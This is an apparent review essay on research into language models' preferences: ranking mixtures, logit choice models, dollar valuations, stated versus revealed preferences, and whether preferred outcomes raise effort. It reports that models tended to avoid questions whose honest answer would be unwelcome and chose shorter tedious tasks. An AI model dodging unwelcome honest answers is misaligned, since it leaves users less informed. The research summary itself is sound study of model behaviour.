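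In one case, the OpenAI model GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model may draw on several rankings, each consistent by itself. Suppose it picks one of these at random before each answer:

- cherries, bananas, apples
- bananas, apples, cherries
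- apples, cherries, bananas

A model that switches at random between three rankings, using each equally often, can choose cherries over bananas two times in three, bananas over apples two times in three, and apples over cherries two times in three. In one study, a mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. The number of rankings needed varied with the task. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, needed only one for car dilemmas but about three for jokes.

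Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rankings reflect the incompatible values of the many people whose writing and feedback trained the models. But DeepSeek-R1 14B and Qwen 2.5 14B needed about three rankings for city populations, which have only one correct order. Those extra rankings must come from something other than values, such as different ways of guessing, and so may some of the moral rankings. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had several rankings.

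Their test also doesn't quite reject the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. They say that Thurstone models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. That is true if every outcome has the same variance, but Mazeika and colleagues let the variances differ. Suppose three outcomes have averages of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 8.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The second is then chosen over the third 84% of the time, but the first is chosen over the third only 75% of the time, which violates the condition. Unequal variances can't explain the case of the athlete, the executive and the old woman, though, because the model always gives an outcome with a higher average more than a 50% chance of being chosen over one with a lower average.

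The rest of the apparent conflict comes from asking different questions. Fifty items form 1,225 pairs. A ranking that predicts 95% of them correctly gets about 61 wrong, and enough repetitions can show that those errors are not random. A single ranking can therefore be a good approximation without being exactly right. The studies do disagree about the errors. Mazeika and colleagues treat them as noise that shrinks as models grow, whereas Chawla and colleagues, who tested models with at most 35 billion parameters, find structure in them. It would be worth repeating the latter test on the largest models, using the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues described.

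### Single tokens and the order of the options

A language model produces text in units called tokens. Before each one, it computes a number called a logit for every possible token. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that when a model answers with a single token, its choice has the form of the logit model that economists use to study people's choices. This is the Boltzmann model again, with logits in place of total rewards and a precision of 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If the logit for "A" exceeds the logit for "B" by 2, the odds in favour of "A" are about 7 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and about 55 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5. Adding a random shock from a particular distribution to each logit and picking the token with the highest total gives the same probabilities. An economist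 has to estimate a person's scores from their choices, but an observer with access to a model's weights can read the logits directly.

This match doesn't show that the model has stable preferences. Every model that picks tokens this way fits the logit model, whatever it chooses, because its logits can change with every prompt. As with Shah's score for every history, the claim has content only if the same score has to fit several prompts. Buchanan and Foster therefore offered twelve models many pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on six conditions, including these:

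| Condition | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| **Favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk** | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| **Choices from three pairs form no cycle** | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| **Identical portfolios are equally likely picks** | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| **A worse third portfolio doesn't change the odds between the other two** | 0.122 | 0.920 |

The models responded consistently to returns and risk, but also to features that shouldn't matter. A score near 0 in the third row means the model nearly always picks the same label when both portfolios are identical. A score of 0.122 in the last row means the odds change by a factor of about 15.

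Buchanan and Foster measured the first two rows after removing the effect of position. Suppose being listed first adds 3 to an option's logit, and being the better portfolio adds 1. When the better portfolio comes first, the first option leads by 4. When it comes second, the first option leads by 2. Half the difference between these leads is 1, which is the better portfolio's advantage. But in both orders the model will usually pick whichever portfolio comes first. The corrected scores therefore describe a consistent tendency in the logits, while a user who asks once gets a choice that also depends on the order. Buchanan and Foster note that this matters only when the model is close to indifferent. That is true of the model's final choice, but many pairs of portfolios are similar enough to be affected.

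The last row conflicts with the logit model but not necessarily with a ranking. If adding a third portfolio changes the odds between the first two from 9:1 to 3:1, the language model still favours the same one, so the gap between their scores shrinks but their order stays the same.

Buchanan and Foster attributed a score to each model by assuming that it values a portfolio at μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the portfolio's expected return, σ its standard deviation and β the model's aversion to risk. Their estimates of β ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. For example, a safe portfolio might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one 10% and 30%. With β = 0.007, the estimate for GPT-4o, the safe portfolio scores 4.1 and the risky one 3. With β = 0.004, the estimate for Gemma 4, they score 4.5 and 6. GPT-4o should therefore choose the safe portfolio and Gemma 4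 the risky one. In the models with public weights, the formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the corrected logit gaps.

They also trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, to have two specified levels of risk aversion, and its choices afterwards matched the targets closely. This helps check the method, because observers rarely know the score they are trying to recover. All of these results come from answers given without reasoning. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found widespread violations of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, but fewer when models reasoned for longer.

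### Preferences in dollars

The tests so far check whether a model ranks options consistently. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran a stricter test by asking for amounts of money. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked for the most that person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another.

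Suppose a model answers that someone would pay up to $400 for one flight and $450 for another, and the flights cost $300 and $380. The first offer is worth $100 more than its price and the second $70 more, so the second should have to be $30 cheaper to match the first. If the model answers that it would have to be $60 cheaper, its answers don't fit a single dollar value for each flight. Ford and colleagues asked each model each question 15 times and compared the averages, so that random variation in single answers wouldn't count as inconsistency. They allowed each item any value and assumed only that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price.

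No single set of values fitted all the answers for any of the six models. The typical error of the best-fitting values was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The two kinds of question gave significantly different results in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model.

The assumption about money may explain part of this, since an extra dollar may matter more to someone who has just paid a high rent. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because the apartments cost several times as much as the hotel rooms, yet the choices between apartments fitted far better. The hotel test was also stricter in one respect, because it covered only three rooms at three prices each and so had fewer values to adjust.

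These results are compatible with the 94.4% accuracy that Zhou and Ackerman found, because a model can rank every flight correctly and still give the wrong dollar differences between them. The two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in only one to six of the 48 comparisons per model, so the rankings mostly agreed. The models in this study were also estimating what somebody else would pay, so inconsistent answers may be evidence that a model is poor at such estimates, and little evidence about any preferences of its own. Ford and colleagues add that people's stated willingness to pay depends on how a question is framed too, and that their study hasn't yet compared the models with people on the same questions.

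### Principles and cases

People's revealed preferences can differ from their stated preferences, which are what they say they would choose. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, looked for this gap in language models. They wrote 23 questions about general principles, paired each with several concrete cases, and compared how often a model endorsed a principle with how often it followed it in the cases. The two frequencies differed by 0.371 on average for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions.

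Some of these gaps aren't inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 said it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two. Gu and colleagues count the last answer as a departure from the principle. A single score fits all three answers if it counts each death caused by swerving as three deaths. Swerving then counts as three deaths when it kills one person and six when it kills two, while not swerving counts as five in both cases. In another example, GPT-4.1 said people put looks before money when choosing partners. It chose the more attractive partner when told it was Peter, and the richer one when told it was Kate. The model may have been predicting the choices of two different people, who need not rank looks and money the same way.

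Other examples are harder to explain away. If a model writes that language models should avoid gender stereotypes, then completes a sentence about a nurse with "she" and one about an engineer with "he", it isn't following its principle. The model had to choose between "she" and "he", with no neutral option, but it could have chosen without regard to occupation.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that the cases were hypothetical, so the model never faced a real choice. In their experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to start on the one they picked. The options were shorter and longer versions of the same task, Quora-style questions, and professional tasks from the GDPval set. The researchers cut the professional tasks off after 300 tokens, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

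Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative and of similar length. This difference was larger in more capable models. Models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of this effect implies that, other things being equal, they would pick such a question about one time in seven.

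The strongest preference was for what Wang and colleagues call leisure. They let models write freely, then had a language model write questions that would elicit similar text. Nearly all the models preferred these leisure questions to every kind of question that people had asked. What the models wrote freely therefore predicted which questions they chose, a more demanding test than predicting further choices of the same kind. But the leisure questions were synthetic while the others came from real users, and the models also preferred well-written questions, so part of the preference may be for the quality of the question.

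Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had fewer cycles, but this result partly depends on how they treated position. For the Quora-style questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67, and it weakened only a little when they excluded models that strongly favoured one position. For the professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all the models, because choices that form a cycle are incoherent whatever causes them. Their approach measures the choices a user would get. Subtracting the effect of position before looking for cycles, as Buchanan and Foster do, is also reasonable, but it measures the preferences that remain once the order no longer matters.

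### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If a model's scores describe goals, it should work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman tested this using their fitted scores. They told each model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The entries were essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese to English. For each task, the model wrote one entry with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking at stake and another with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not told what was at stake, then judged which entry was better.

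The researchers repeated the comparison with other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could write better entries and that the judges would notice.

| First entry compared with second | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **High-ranked outcome; low-ranked outcome** | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| **Told to make an effort; not told** | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| **Told it is "world-class"; told it is "skilled"** | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
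| **Harmful outcome; no outcome** | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The high-ranked outcomes made no clear difference for any model on any task, in more than 8,000 comparisons. Telling a model to make an effort clearly improved its entries in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so models can write better than they normally do, and the judges can detect the improvement. The last row shows that the stakes can also affect the writing, at least when they involve something that training has probably taught the models to avoid.

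One explanation for the null result is that even the low-ranked outcomes were often good. A model may prefer saving lives in one country to saving lives in another and still try equally hard for both. But this doesn't explain why, as Zhou and Ackerman report, offering the preferred outcomes produced no better work than offering nothing. Another possibility is that the models didn't believe in the sponsor. They could then still have a real goal, but this explanation would also have to account for why harmful outcomes made their work worse.

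This result conflicts in substance with Mazeika and colleagues' description of the scores as value systems that guide a model's actions, because the scores didn't guide how well the models wrote in this experiment. They may still guide other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

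The conflict with Wang and colleagues comes mostly from differences in what the researchers measured. A model can consistently pick one task over another without working harder on the task it prefers. To compare choice and effort directly, researchers could offer a model a short, tedious task that funds a low-ranked outcome and a longer one that funds a high-ranked outcome. If the model kept choosing the short task however far apart it ranked the outcomes, the ranking would be a poor guide to what the model will work for.
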